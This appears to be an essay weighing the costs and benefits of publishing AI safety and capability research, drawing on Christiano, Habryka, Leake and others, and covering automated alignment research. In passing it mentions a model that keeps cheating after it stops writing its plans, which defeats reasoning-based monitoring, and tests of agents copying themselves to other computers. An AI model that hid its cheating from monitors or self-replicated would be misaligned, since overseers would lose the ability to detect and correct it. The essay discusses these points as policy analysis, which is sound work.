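Accounts of the history of chain-of-thought prompting differ. Conjecture emphasised the years it took to spread. Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), wrote that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. He thought it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't work very well yet.

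Both accounts can be true, because discovering a technique and adopting it are separate steps. An earlier paper would have made little difference if adoption depended on better models, but it could have brought adoption forward by a year or more if the technique had just been overlooked.

Conjecture also argued that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so researchers can't assume that someone else will soon pick up every useful idea. This was a good point about 2020, when only a handful of groups could train a model like GPT-3. Competition among AI companies is much heavier in 2026, so by the same reasoning a capability insight is now likely to go unused for less time.

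### How hard alignment is

People who expect alignment to be extremely hard have more reason to want secrecy. If most of the work is theory that can't be hurried, having more years to do it matters more than having more collaborators. Open publication is much more useful if alignment is closer to ordinary engineering.

A related disagreement is about what the current work achieves. One reader accused Leake of treating helpful AI as bad merely because the wrong people would use it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where she had posted, defended her by separating two goals: getting a system to do what its developer wants in the short term, and making sure a much more powerful system doesn't cause a catastrophe. He thought progress on the first doesn't carry over well to the second and mostly lets companies build dangerous systems faster.

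When estimating the margin, Habryka would put the safety work that a method like RLHF saves at close to zero, while Christiano would put it at a substantial amount. They could agree about the method's effect on capabilities and still disagree about publishing it. Chan suspected that his biggest disagreement with Leake was also about the value of existing alignment work. He wrote that if he believed this work did nothing for alignment, he would agree that people should stop publishing it, and might even argue that they should stop doing it.

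### Information about what models can do

Some safety work produces knowledge about models without changing them. When an evaluation group tests whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer, the result can warn governments, but it can also persuade investors that agents are worth funding. Testers may also have to improve the agent to find out what it can do.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued for sharing what models can do, including small improvements in agent design when testers can't separate them from the results. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and trust precautions that don't work, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. He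 also thought that the people pushing hardest for faster progress learn the least from such reports, because they use the models every day.

He had a separate argument about language model agents, which were attracting little investment in 2023 compared with the models themselves. He expected investment to catch up later and find the easy improvements then. Speeding up AI by a day through better agents might therefore slow it down by about half a day later on. He also thought that a day later, when AI is more dangerous and more people are working on the problem, might be worth two days now. If *r* is the share of the day that comes back, the net effect in present days is

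−1 + 2*r*.

This is zero at *r* = 0.5, so he was ambivalent about speeding up agents. He considered values of *r* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which give results from −1 to +0.8.

The argument about agents is weaker in 2026. Agents have become major commercial products, and Christiano expected *r* to be lower, or even negative, in areas that already attract a lot of investment. He also considered agents unusually safe because they work in steps that people can read. OpenAI later found that a model can keep cheating after it stops writing down its plans, which makes readable steps less reassuring. His argument for sharing test results has weakened less, since he thought the benefits clearly outweighed the downsides even without the argument about agents.

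Christiano didn't think a small group should act against the consensus on risk. He believed most safety researchers supported sharing this information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it. ARC Evals (now METR), which he was advising, was more cautious. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents.

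### When AI systems do the research

Most of these positions date from 2023 and 2024, when people did nearly all AI research. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI research will run without human involvement by the end of 2028. Even if it takes longer than that, AI systems may be among the most important readers of a paper published now.

This weakens Gao's argument that having ideas is much easier than finding out which ones work. A company with thousands of research agents could have them read every safety paper and obscure forum post and test anything that might improve training. A speculative idea would then be more useful to the company than it was when busy engineers had to choose what to try. But large experiments would still need a lot of computing power, and the agents would produce plenty of ideas of their own, so any single paper would also matter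 less. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer measures of success and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast comes from a model that its author worked on for about a week and calls highly uncertain. The recommendations include building benchmarks and research proposals that automated safety researchers can use, and asking companies to give safety researchers privileged access to their tools. A researcher who accepts this forecast has a strong reason to publish well-defined safety problems, because automated safety research lacks clear targets.

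There is already some evidence that this can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of alignment failure, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures while largely preserving general capability.

That result makes it easier to follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, because an AI system can search through many methods for one with little effect on capabilities. The search would need an upper limit on capability gains, since a requirement to preserve capability only guards against losses. But if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics and programming, much the same procedure would search for ways to make models more capable. So a researcher might reasonably publish the training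 methods her AI systems found and be more careful about publishing how she got the systems to find them.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for trying extremely hard to make automated alignment research work. On that view, a new method for automating it could be among the most valuable safety results and also among the hardest to release.

Secrecy also becomes harder in practice. A researcher who uses a company's AI system to develop an idea sends that idea to the company's computers, and keeping it secret then depends on the company's rules about customer data. Leake's policy would require her to use a model on her own machine, which will usually be weaker, or to work without AI while others use it.

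Christiano's policy requires considering each result separately, but there may also be too many results for that. If automated researchers produced 200 safety results a week and each took three hours to review, an organisation would need 15 full-time reviewers. It could review only the basic insights and release or withhold the rest by a fixed rule, or it could let AI systems review the results. The reviewer might then be the same model that produced the result, with the same blind spots.
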